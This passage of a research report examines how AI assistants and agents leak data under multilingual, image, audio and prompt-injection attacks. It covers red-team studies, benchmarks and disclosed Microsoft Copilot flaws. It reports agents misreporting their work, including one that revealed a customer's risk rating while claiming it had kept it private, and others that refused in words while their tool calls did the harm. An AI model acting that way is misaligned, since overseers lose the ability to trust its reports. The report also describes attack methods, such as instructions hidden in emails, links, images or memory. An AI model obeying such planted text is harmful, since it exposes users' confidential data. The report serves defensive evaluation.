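A company that uses a leading model would probably see lower leak rates than the Singapore testers did. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two models in the contest, leaked its code in response to the first technique. Most of the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models never leaked theirs, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Slightly older models from the same developers did, such as Claude Opus 4.8 after a request in Turkish and GPT-5.4 after one involving Chinese.

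Both exercises used made-up secrets, so neither shows how well a model protects real information. Gemma 4 31B leaked its code to the Nevan agent in English, but disclosed no records in Otroshi Shahreza's tests with invented patients and employees. It may protect a diagnosis better than a meaningless string, or the agent may have been more persistent.

### A Thai bank's assistant in four language formats

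KBTG, the technology arm of the Thai bank KASIKORNBANK, had its staff assistant, Jingjai, tested through Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The OECD describes the Sandbox as a scheme that gives companies access to specialist testers and leads to a published report. Jingjai uses RAG to answer employees' questions about insurance and financial benefits. It is supposed to give facts, not recommendations.

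The case study *Jingjai* describes how the security company Vulcan tested the assistant in English, Thai, a mixture of the two, and Romanised Thai (Thai written in Latin letters). Vulcan combined 11 threats with 29 attack techniques and four language formats to make 1,276 test cases, or 319 per format. It also repeated attacks in separate sessions to look for intermittent failures. The work took a team of fewer than three people about two weeks.

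Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English, but Vulcan didn't publish the rates and warned that the sample was limited. If the success rate were around 20%, a difference of up to about six percentage points between two sets of 319 cases could easily be due to chance. Three of the threats concerned disclosing system prompts, internal system details or login information, but the rates also covered threats other than leaks, including misinformation, fraud and local political topics.

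Romanised Thai had a lower success rate. Vulcan concluded that the assistant often didn't understand the requests well enough to comply. Mondal and colleagues suspected the same of their models in Punjabi. Jingjai had passed a basic ability check in all four formats before the test, so a short language check may not detect this problem.

In the failure that GovInsider reports, Jingjai named specific shares when asked in Thai which were the best to buy. KBTG had not approved it to give investment advice, which is a regulated activity, but the answer leaked nothing confidential.

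The case study also describes a possible leak in Romanised Thai. When a tester asked Jingjai how it prepared its answers, it began to describe its retrieval settings, data fields and tools. The published reply stops before the details, and the case study doesn't say whether KBTG confirmed that they were accurate. Models sometimes invent plausible descriptions of how they work. The example included no employee or customer records, but an attacker could use the details, if accurate, to plan further attempts.

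Jingjai replied in fluent Thai, so it evidently understood this question. Its poor comprehension of Romanised Thai may have lowered the average success rate, but it didn't prevent the only disclosure that Vulcan published. The case study gives no English results for the investment request or the question about internal details, so it doesn't show that language caused either failure.

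## Multilingual tests of AI agents that handle sensitive data

Jingjai only answers questions, so any leak would appear in its replies. An assistant that uses tools may leak data by emailing the wrong person, while the user sees only a confirmation that the message was sent. Testers therefore need to read the whole record of a run, including which files the assistant opened and what it sent to whom.

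Language also matters at more points when an assistant uses tools. The assistant has to understand the request, choose a tool, enter names the way the software expects and interpret the result. A mistake at any of these steps can stop a leak as easily as a legitimate task.

### Refusals, failures and harmful actions

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested ten models and tried to tell refusals from failures. They sent harmful requests in English and six other languages, each with a link to a relevant web page. A model could refuse to open the page, or open it and then refuse to help. On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of English requests and 67.4% of requests in other languages. A greater readiness to use tools does not fully explain this difference, because the four commercial models opened the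 page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, a Nigerian language, but for harmful requests the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo.

After opening the page, the commercial models gave harmful answers to 46.5% of English requests and 60.7% of those in four low-resource languages (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole). The rate for the four smallest models fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, apparently because they often failed to understand the low-resource requests. They could state the aim of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0–48.4% of the low-resource ones, depending on the language. Another model sorted their non-harmful answers and classed 70.1% of the English ones as refusals, compared with 23.3% of the Lao ones. Nearly all the remaining Lao answers were misunderstandings or unusable text. No person checked the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain.

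In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 108 improper office requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. They recorded what the models did with simulated tools. When the system prompt told the models to refuse unethical requests, 14 models took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, 4 did so less often, and 12 had the same rate in both languages, mostly zero. The largest gap was in Llama 3.1 8B, which acted harmfully on 1.2% of English requests and 40.2% of Hindi ones. Without the instruction to refuse, the overall rate of harmful actions rose from 2.8% to 13.6%.

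In 8.6% of the cases where a model made a substantial tool call, it refused or objected in its reply while the call carried out the harmful request. A tester who read only the replies could have marked these runs as safe. The true share is uncertain because a person who checked Portuguese cases agreed with only two-thirds of the scoring model's labels for this behavior.

Bonás and colleagues also paired 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate tasks that used the same tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every legitimate task in all five languages, so it was able to use the tools, but it took no harmful action when given the matching harmful requests.

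### Leakage results from the international agent test

The agent test by Seah and colleagues had 79 leakage tasks and 77 fraud tasks in each language. Government institutes supplied fluent speakers of English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu to score the runs. The organisers did not name the two agents, but described one as larger and closed and the other as smaller and open.

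Depending on the language, the larger agent behaved safely in about 33–57% of tasks and the smaller one in 14–35%. The two agents' combined rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only the larger agent was generally safer in English, and not for every kind of risk.

The national teams reported the leakage results in several appendices. The table gives the percentage of leakage tasks that each agent handled safely. The English, Japanese and Chinese figures combine the teams' results for three types of task.

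| Language | Larger agent | Smaller agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 59–62 | 9–14 |
| French | 57 | 24 |
| Japanese | 56 | 20 |
| Hindi | 52 | 25 |
| Swahili | 52 | 24 |
| Chinese | 46 | 29 |
| Korean | 45 | 18 |

The English scores are ranges because the teams reported different results for the same tasks. The Korean figures appear to leave out runs that graders could not assess. In Farsi, the larger agent scored 2 points lower than in English and the smaller one 8 points higher. The Telugu team published no separate leakage rates, but across all tasks the two agents scored about 25 and 10 points lower than in English.

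English was therefore the safest language for the larger agent and the least safe for the smaller one. Most of the larger agent's gaps could be due to chance, since a rate near 50% on 79 tasks has a margin of error of about 11 points. Only the Chinese and Korean gaps, at roughly 15 points, are nearly large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The overall rates also combine three types of task with different results. In 29 leakage tasks, the user openly asked for something improper, such as another person's chat history. The larger agent refused about a third of these in English and French, 24% in Japanese, 21% in Swahili and 17% in Chinese. This fits the expectation that refusals weaken outside English, but the difference between English and Chinese is only about five tasks.

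In another 25 tasks, a harmless request led the agent to content containing a hidden instruction. The larger agent avoided carrying out the instruction in 84% of these tasks in English, 92% in French and 56% in Chinese. The smaller agent avoided it in 4% of tasks in English and 48% in Swahili. The smaller agent was probably often unable to follow the hidden instruction in Swahili, rather than better at recognising attacks, since it refused none of the 29 openly improper requests in that language.

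The Canadian team suggests the same explanation for its Farsi results. Tools failed more often in Farsi, and agents that began a harmful task often finished it in English but only partly in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The final 25 tasks were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a file of messages, one of which contained a password. An agent that couldn't operate its tools failed these tasks, but an agent that couldn't carry out a hidden instruction could pass the tasks that contained one. Poor language skills can therefore raise or lower a combined leakage rate. In Telugu, the larger agent failed for technical reasons in about 14% of leakage tasks, compared with 1.3% in English.

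The Korean team provides the strongest evidence that language affected behaviour, because it compared individual tasks with their translations. Of 239 pairs, 62 were safe in both languages, 118 in neither, 50 only in English and 9 only in Korean. If language made no difference, random variation between runs should favour each language about equally, and a split as uneven as 50 to 9 would occur less than once in a million times.

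The pairs combine leakage with fraud, and translation errors in the tools may have contributed to the results. The team also noticed that the agents tended to ask for confirmation in English but act immediately in Korean. An agent that acts without asking can send data to the wrong person even if it would refuse an openly improper request.

The Canadian team also ran the Farsi and Telugu requests through Granite Guardian, a small model that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless. It flagged 96.5% of the leakage requests in both languages. That matches 28 out of 29, so the team probably tested only the openly improper requests and didn't measure how many legitimate ones the model would block.

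### Errors by scoring models

Two scoring models also assessed every run. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of runs and the other on 23–41%, with the highest rates usually in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The scoring models were usually too lenient, but in Chinese both were stricter than the human graders.

Leakage was harder to score than fraud. The scoring models disagreed with people on 20% and 34% of English leakage tasks, 25% and 52% of Hindi ones, and about 45% of Swahili ones. The Chinese appendix gives 52% and 65%, which is above the highest overall figure for any language in the main report. The Chinese figures appear to include runs that people could not assess, which the main report leaves out.

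Errors this large can change a test's conclusions. On the English leakage tasks with hidden instructions, people judged the larger agent safe in 84% of runs, while a scoring model rated it safe in 28%. On the harmless English tasks, people judged the larger agent safe in 68% of runs and the smaller one in 28%. The scoring model rated the larger agent safe in 68% and the smaller one in 72%, so a company relying on it would have had no reason to prefer the larger agent.

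Many disagreements between people and the scoring models arose when an agent started an improper task and then paused to ask for details. People counted this as a failure because the agent had already partly complied, but the scoring models sometimes counted it as a pass. Scoring errors could also depend on the language. In one fraud task, both agents complied in English and in Telugu, but a scoring model marked this as a failure in English and a pass in Telugu. Such mistakes would make the agents look safer in Telugu than they were.

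### Privacy results from the earlier chat test

The network's previous exercise, reported in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two chat models without tools, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Malay. People judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were slightly better in English overall, and those in the other languages were within about 10–15 points of it.

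The privacy category reversed this pattern. English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. The English answers often began with a warning and then gave the information anyway. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because the comparison picks the best of several languages. If a model's true rate were 85% in nine languages, the highest of nine independent scores on 148 prompts would average about four points too high.

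Like the privacy prompts that Mondal and colleagues used, some of these were requests for help invading people's privacy, and the models had no confidential records to disclose. The lower English scores therefore don't show that a company assistant would leak more data in English.

The jailbreaking category was closer to a leak test because it included attempts to make a model reveal a password. Safeguards were weakest there, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The published rates combine the password attempts with other kinds of attack. The testers also put the standing instructions and the attack in one message, whereas a company would normally put its instructions in a separate system prompt.

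The scoring model's judgments differed from people's most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Chinese (10.6%). Japanese was not among the three worst languages for scoring in the agent test. Scoring errors are therefore not confined to low-resource languages, and the worst languages can differ between tests.

### Repeated attempts in seven languages

Both international exercises made only one attempt at each request. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker adapts to refusals and keeps trying. Software played a user who pursued an illicit goal over several messages, with up to ten plans for each request. The researchers used 44 illicit tasks, each worded four ways, in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. They compared three agents built on Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash across these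 languages.

To compare languages, they estimated the chance that a plan would succeed if every earlier plan for that request had failed. They assumed that changing the language multiplies this chance by a constant ratio, *r*:

chance in another language = chance in English × *r*

A ratio above 1 means the agent gives in sooner than in English. For 13 of the 18 ratios (three agents in six languages), the 95% confidence interval included 1, so there was no clear difference. Gemini gave in sooner in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. Qwen gave in later in Hindi and Telugu, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. Testing 18 ratios would produce about one such difference by chance, so some of the five are probably real, but they don't follow the amount of training text available in each language.

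Qwen's result in Telugu, a ratio between 0.44 and 0.74, may also reflect failure to complete harmful tasks rather than safety. Talokar and colleagues found that Qwen often called the expected tools but produced output that did not achieve the attacker's goal. Yet on harmless tasks it scored 76% in Telugu and 79% in English, which suggests that it was almost equally capable in both. Those scores came from checklists of tool use, which had also given high marks to some of the failed harmful runs, so the harmless test may have missed the same weakness.

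These results conflict less with those of Nawal and colleagues than they seem to. Nawal and colleagues found some of their largest increases in page-opening in Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole, which Talokar and colleagues did not test. Opening a page is also only the first step of a harmful task, and an attacker with ten plans has many chances to get past an early refusal in English.

Few of the illicit tasks resembled Dana asking for a colleague's salary, so the results don't show how much company data an agent would disclose in a low-resource language.

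### Ordinary tasks without an attacker

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested how agents handle data when nobody is trying to steal it. Baek, Noh and colleagues reported the results in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (June 2026). The 12 tasks included preparing for a new employee, answering a question about a late delivery and writing help pages from customer records.

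The institutes looked for five kinds of failure. An agent might not recognise sensitive data, such as a password in a handover file. It might send information to the wrong audience or break a written policy. It might also collect or pass on more than the task required, or open records outside the task.

The institutes tested three unnamed agents: two large closed models (A and B) and one large open model (C). Each institute built its own version of the simulated workplace and ran every task ten times with each agent, for a total of 720 runs. A scoring model checked each run against a list of specific questions, such as whether an email contained an access key. The table combines the published counts for all 12 tasks and leaves out 17 runs that did not finish.

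| Agent and institute | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, Singapore | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| A, Korea | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| B, Singapore | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| B, Korea | 51% | 77% | 33% |
| C, Singapore | 57% | 46% | 21% |
| C, Korea | 47% | 43% | 23% |

No agent was fully correct and fully safe in every run. Agents often mishandled data even when they completed the task correctly. In Singapore's tests, agent A completed 63 runs correctly, but only 22 of those (35%) were fully safe. Of its 53 runs with at least one mistake in the work, 35 (66%) were fully safe. Some of this difference comes from the mix of tasks, but failing at a task can also prevent a leak, for example when the agent never sends the email that could have contained a secret.

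To reduce this problem, the institutes marked a safety question as untested if the agent never reached the relevant step. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives an example from an earlier round with different models. In Korea's runs, the weakest agent met only 7% of the requirements for doing the work and left 82% of the safety questions untested. Its 60% pass rate on the remaining questions is therefore weak evidence of its safety.

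In the June test's delivery task, a pushy customer asked for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. Agents A and C completed the task correctly in all ten of Singapore's runs, but neither was fully safe in any run. Agent B was safe in every run. In a refund task, one agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk rating, then told the customer the rating and reported that it had kept it private.

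A run could fall short of fully safe without leaking anything, for example if the agent read more records than it needed, so the share of runs with a leak is probably lower than the table suggests. But the examples confirm Fu and colleagues' finding, from a simulated office, that agents disclose protected information in ordinary work.

Baek and colleagues do not name a test language, but their published instructions and conversations are in English, so their results do not compare languages. They do show how much test design can affect results. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, agent B was fully correct and safe in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's, although both institutes used the same model. This 23-point gap is larger than most of the leakage gaps between languages in the international test, where teams had also changed parts of the tools during translation.

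The scoring model did much better here than in the international test. Its answers matched human reviewers' on 99.3% of the questions they checked from Singapore's runs and 95.6% from Korea's. The narrow, factual questions probably helped. It still sometimes mistook an agent's failure to do the task for safe behaviour. One agent had to summarise a set of reports without revealing their secrets, but it read only the titles. The scoring model counted this as a protective measure, while a human reviewer marked the question as untested.

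A red team needs to measure how often an assistant leaks data during ordinary tasks before it can attribute leaks to an attack. If the assistant includes a diagnosis in 15% of routine emails in Swahili, and an attack in Swahili produces the same rate, the attack hasn't increased leakage.

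## Experiments with instructions carried by images, audio and scanned documents

In a controlled test from 2025, models refused harmful requests less often when the text was in an image. The effect was largest in languages with less training text and almost absent in English. The test used no confidential data. In a later experiment with private document stores, an instruction inside an image extracted about as much data as the same instruction typed. The speech tests described here measured only harmful answers, not data leakage.

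### How a model reads an image

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Suppose Dana uploads a photo of a delivery note and types a question. Software divides the photo into small squares, and a vision encoder converts the squares into lists of numbers that represent shapes and their arrangement. Another component converts these lists into the format the model uses for words, so the model can process the photo and the question as one sequence.

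Developers train these models on huge numbers of images paired with text. Because many of the images contain writing, the models learn to read words in a photo without separate text-recognition software. As with retrieved documents, nothing in the process reliably separates instructions from other content.

Suppose Dana types "What does this say?" and attaches a picture of a sentence asking for everyone's salary. An input judge that receives only typed text gets a harmless question. Training the judge better in Dana's language wouldn't help, because the words in the picture never reach it. Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Embedding Space*, point out that common prompt injection detectors examine a request's text but not the pixels of an attached image. Anthropic, however, says that its classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context, including manipulated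 images.

Some systems run text recognition on scanned documents and give the model the extracted words, which a filter can also inspect, while others give the model the page as an image. Similarly, some voice assistants transcribe speech before the model receives it, while others let the model process the sound directly. Testers need to know which design a system uses before they can explain a leak.

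Experiments need to separate visible text from text that people can't notice. A sentence printed across a picture tests whether the safeguards cover images at all, while a hidden one also tests whether an employee who looks at the file would catch the attack. Spoken instructions can't be seen, and the model has to process the speaker's accent and pronunciation as well as the language.

### The same requests as text and as images

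Derner and Batistič took their requests from AttaQ, a collection of 1,402 harmful prompts in seven categories, including personal data. They drew three samples of 140 prompts and machine-translated them from English into Czech, French, German, Slovenian, Spanish and Valencian, a variety of Catalan. They sent each prompt as typed text and as a picture of that text, both with and without a jailbreak in the system prompt. GPT-4o labelled the answers.

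The team tested three models in June 2025. The table gives the percentage of prompts that got a harmful answer without the jailbreak.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini, typed | GPT-4.1 mini, image | Llama 4 Scout, typed | Llama 4 Scout, image | Qwen2-VL 72B, typed | Qwen2-VL 72B, image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Spanish | 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
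| French | 1 | 13 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| German | 2 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Czech | 1 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 22 |
| Slovenian | 2 | 21 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 29 |
| Valencian | 1 | 32 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 16 |

Averaged over the three models, the English rate was 4.7% for typed text and 4.0% for images. The rate was higher for images than for typed text in Slovenian (24.0% against 5.3%), Czech (18.7% against 2.3%) and Valencian (18.0% against 3.0%). In German, French and Spanish, it was between four and seven percentage points higher for images.

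The weakness was clearest when both the language and the input type changed. A red team would have seen little sign of a language problem if it had tested all seven languages only as typed text, where average rates were between 1.3% and 5.3%, and would have found no average increase if it had tested images only in English.

The effect also depended on the model. Llama 4 Scout gave fewer harmful answers to English images than to English text, and showed no difference in German. GPT-4.1 mini was very resistant to typed requests in every language but gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the Valencian images. It refused 79% of Slovenian requests sent as text and 54% of those sent as images. Harmful answers rose by 19 points, which accounts for most of the drop in refusals.

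Adding the jailbreak didn't reliably make images more effective. In six languages, GPT-4.1 mini gave more harmful answers to images alone than to images with the jailbreak, and in Slovenian it gave the same number. Derner and Batistič suggest that the jailbreak may sometimes have alerted the model to the attack.

Translation errors can't easily explain the increase within a language, because the typed and image versions contained the same words. They may explain some of the differences between languages, since the team checked only a sample of the translations and produced the Valencian version from the Spanish one. One possible cause is that a picture of text gives the model a weaker signal of harm, which would matter more in languages where that signal is already weak. The study didn't examine the models' internals, so this is untested. It covered only languages written in the Latin alphabet,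 and the team ran no statistical tests on the differences.

This test, like the text-only refusal tests, gave the models no confidential records to protect, so it doesn't measure a leak rate for any language.

Appen's *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* reports, by contrast, that text-only attacks were slightly more effective overall than attacks that paired text with an image. The company sent 726 adversarial prompts, some of each kind, to each of four models, and human annotators rated almost 3,000 answers. Pixtral 12B gave harmful answers about 62% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 10–11% of the time. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

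The two studies also used images differently. Appen combined images with typed text, while Derner and Batistič put the whole request in the image and typed nothing. If part of a harmful request is typed, a model trained to refuse harmful text requests may still refuse it. If Appen's prompts were mainly in English, its result would be close to the English average in the table.

Newer models appear to handle such combinations better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with forbidden requests that combine text and images. These tests also concern harmful content.

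### Images that change the model's task

Image-based prompt injection uses an instruction in an image to replace the user's task. This form of attack matters most for outsiders, who can send a company an image but can't type into its assistant.

Text that is hard for people to see can also be hard for a model to read. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to use text in a photo to make GPT-4 Turbo produce a fixed phrase instead of describing the photo. With conspicuous text, the attack succeeded in 73–100% of attempts, depending on the wording. With text designed to escape human notice, the best version succeeded in 64%. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and producing a harmless phrase is much easier than finding a record and sending it to someone.

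Other tests found large differences between models. *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, by Yeo and Choi (2025), reports that GPT-4o followed an instruction in an image, while Claude 3 acknowledged it but refused to produce the harmful content. The study gave images only to these two models. Yeo and Choi call their results indicative because they kept incomplete logs.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) is a broader study, covering 12 models and 600 images. It concerns assistants in wearable devices, which an attacker could target by placing written instructions in the wearer's surroundings. Vulnerability varied substantially between models and between tasks, and models with stronger reasoning weren't necessarily more resistant. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will ignore instructions in the photos its staff take.

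*AVERT* (2026), a study of defences, includes attacks that come closer to a leak. In some of them, the image contains instructions telling the assistant to email the user's question to an attacker. If Dana's question included a colleague's diagnosis, the email would disclose it. But these attacks target what the user has just typed, not records in a company's files. Other attacks in the same group only make the model produce a set phrase, so the group's overall success rate wouldn't be a leak rate. The four models tested are also older open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

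In the invoice task of the Singapore exercise, IMDA used an image that looked like an ordinary invoice to people but contained an instruction that the model could read. The instruction was meant to change the account number for a payment, not to leak data.

### Extracting images from a private store

In October 2026, Jica and colleagues published an experiment that targeted the stored data itself. They built RAG systems that take an image from the user, find a similar one in a private store and answer with an image. A hospital might use such a system to show a doctor a comparable scan, or an office to find a page that resembles a form.

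The search compares images through the numbers that a vision encoder produces. If *q* is the list of numbers for the user's image and *d* is the list for a stored one, the system calculates:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (length of *q* × length of *d*)

The system retrieves the stored image with the highest score and passes it, along with the user's image and typed request, to an image-generating model. The user's image affects which stored image the system retrieves. In the attack, the user's image also carried an instruction to copy the retrieved image, while the typed request was harmless.

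The team used public collections of radiology images, document scans and general web pictures as stand-ins for private data. The automated attacker was given the subject of each store but not its contents, and adapted its queries to the images it got back. The table gives the results after 2,500 queries with each of two generators, the open model Lumina and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. An item counted as recovered if enough local details in the output, such as edges and corners, matched the stored image.

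| Store and number of items | Generator | Items reached | Items recovered | Share of store recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology, 79,793 | Lumina | 999 | 611 | 0.8% |
| Radiology, 79,793 | Gemini | 909 | 593 | 0.7% |
| Documents, 10,537 | Lumina | 923 | 208 | 2.0% |
| Documents, 10,537 | Gemini | 1,043 | 566 | 5.4% |
| Web pictures, 14,154 | Lumina | 748 | 257 | 1.8% |
| Web pictures, 14,154 | Gemini | 631 | 416 | 2.9% |

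The final column combines two steps:

share recovered = share of the store reached × share of reached items that the generator reproduced

For Gemini and the document scans, this is 9.9% × 54.3%, or about 5.4%. The first factor depends heavily on how many queries the attacker can make, although new items became rarer as each run continued. The second is how often the copying worked once the search had found something. Several hundred scanned contracts or sick notes would be a serious leak even if they were a small part of the store.

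The counts probably overstate what an attacker could use. The matching method also flagged roughly 5–13% of unrelated pairs as matches, and a stricter pixel comparison reduced the number of document scans recovered to 318 for Gemini and 141 for Lumina. Lumina often preserved a page's layout but made its text illegible, and a copied payslip with unreadable figures discloses little. Gemini also sometimes copied the attacker's own image instead of the stored one, and the two could look alike.

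The systems had no filters, and the search covered the whole store for every user. If a company limits the search to files the user may open, this attack should return only copies of those files. An outsider might persuade an employee to submit the image, but the copy would go to the employee, and the outsider would still need a way to get it from them. The team tested only attackers who used the system directly, and ran each configuration once.

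With 500 queries per store, the attack recovered 585 distinct images when the instruction was in the image and 607 when it was typed. The image version did slightly worse on radiology and documents and slightly better on web pictures. Putting the instruction in an image therefore gave the attacker no overall advantage in an unprotected system. It could help where a filter blocks the typed version and ignores images, but the experiment didn't test either version against a filter.

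The instructions were in English, so the result fits the English average in Derner and Batistič's test, where images made little difference. It doesn't show whether an instruction in Slovenian or Czech would extract more from a store as an image than as text. Finding out would require testing the same instructions in both languages, as text and as images, with confidential records as the target.

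Jica and colleagues also describe earlier work in which Zhang and colleagues extracted word-for-word text and speech, and close copies of images, from multimodal RAG systems. In another study they cite, Allawati and colleagues could tell whether a particular image was in a private store and could obtain the data associated with it. An output filter that searches text for phone numbers can't find one in a returned picture or recording unless the company first converts that picture or recording to text.

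### Prompt injection results in system cards

Agents that operate a computer usually work from screenshots, so tests of computer use can include instructions that reach the model as images. The main figures in recent system cards combine the results of these attacks with those of other attacks.

OpenAI's September 2026 card reports results on 1,810 coding, tool-use and computer-use attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. They include attempts to steal data, destroy it and make unauthorised payments. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but neither figure can be used as a success rate for image attacks or data leaks.

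OpenAI also tested how often agents caused harm in realistic workplace software, using ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With the usual policy on asking users for confirmation, the rate of improper data disclosure was 4.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure leaks but don't isolate the effect of an instruction in an image.

Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 are lower still. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. If the 129 scenarios were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra may come from different versions of the test, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the two models.

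Results for one kind of interface may not apply to another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but in a system with a graphical interface, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.6, and the two environments differed in more than the use of images. But a company whose assistant reads screens or scans should ask for results from that kind of system rather than rely on coding tests.

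### Speech in different languages and accents

Models that process sound directly use one of two designs. Some turn speech into continuous lists of numbers, much as a vision encoder does with an image. Others split speech into short units of sound and give each one a token, which the model handles alongside its text tokens. With either design, refusal training on text may not carry over to speech.

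In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent 246 harmful requests to 12 models, both as text and as synthetic speech. On average, 17.0% of the text requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones succeeded. Most of the gap came from one model, LLaMA-Omni, whose rate rose from 9.6% to 58.9%. Without it, both averages would be about 18%.

In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests produced clearly separate activations when typed but almost indistinguishable ones when spoken. Qwen2-Audio also represents sound as continuous numbers, but it kept the two kinds of request apart and had similar success rates for text (6.9%) and speech (7.3%). The way a model encodes sound therefore doesn't determine the result by itself. Peng and colleagues suggest that training which aligns speech with text can prevent the gap between them.

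Accents made little difference on average, with attack success rates between 22% and 25% for American, British, Australian and Indian English. The effect was large for some individual models, but its direction varied. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27% with an American accent to about 40% with each of the other three, while SALMONN's fell from 39% to 19% with a British one. Changing the language had a larger effect than changing the accent and generally lowered attack success. Peng and colleagues think the models had too little training in other languages, which would make this another case where models seem safe because they understand the input poorly.

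A second test found more harmful answers outside English. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, sent 520 harmful requests to five open models in six languages. In German, the success rate rose from 3.9% for typed text to 12.3% for unaltered speech. It rose from 4.1% to 6.5% in Italian and from 3.2% to 5.4% in Spanish. The rate was nearly the same in both forms in Portuguese and fell slightly in English, from 2.4% to 2.0%.

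As in Derner and Batistič's results for images, switching away from typed text mattered more in some other languages than in English. A shortage of training text is unlikely to explain the largest gap, because German has plenty. Roh and colleagues suggest that small transcription errors may let harmful requests through, though they didn't test this separately. The two speech studies scored answers differently and used mostly different models, which may explain why they disagree about other languages.

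The choice of test voice can also affect the result. In tests by Roh and colleagues, about 2.5% of requests succeeded with synthetic voices trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Singaporean English, compared with 11.4% when voices built for other languages read English. Real speakers may not sound like either group. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a review, describes other studies in which emotion or the speaker's apparent age and gender changed how often attacks worked. A red team should therefore test with recordings of staff who speak the relevant languages as well as synthetic voices.

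Neither test gave the models protected records, so they cannot show whether a spoken request in German would leak more than a typed one. A leak test for a voice assistant would also need to include ordinary requests with similar-sounding names. If the model mishears "Dana" and looks up the wrong employee, it could disclose that person's record without any attack.

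## Leak flaws disclosed in deployed workplace assistants

Security companies also look for leaks in assistants that businesses already use, and usually publish their findings after the vendor has fixed the flaw. Five of their reports from 2025 and 2026 describe seven flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, counted by CVE identifier (the public reference number of a software flaw). Each flaw could have given an outsider access to a user's data. None of the published attacks depended on a low-resource language or an image containing instructions.

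### Five reports on Microsoft Copilot

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The exploit was "zero-click", meaning that the victim didn't have to click on anything. An email containing instructions for the assistant was enough. In the team's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) calls the fault a "scope violation", in which text from an outsider leads the model to disclose data that the outsider has no right to see.

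An attacker could exploit SearchLeak, a flaw that the data security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, by getting a user to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The assistant treated text in the link as the user's request, and a safeguard on the answer acted too late. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) lists salary information and acquisition plans among the files an attacker might have reached.

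In August, Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of another data security company, disclosed ChatMate. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that could give an attacker continuing control of a user's assistant, because code could escape the isolated environment where Copilot runs it.

CoSnitch, also from August, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that made the assistant act on an attacker's request as soon as the page opened. The report presents this as a threat to enterprises, while Breached.company (2026) states that enterprise versions of Copilot were not affected. Both can be true because an employee may connect a work account to Copilot Personal. Varonis also found that a web page could plant instructions in the assistant's memory, where they would affect later conversations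 until the user deleted them.

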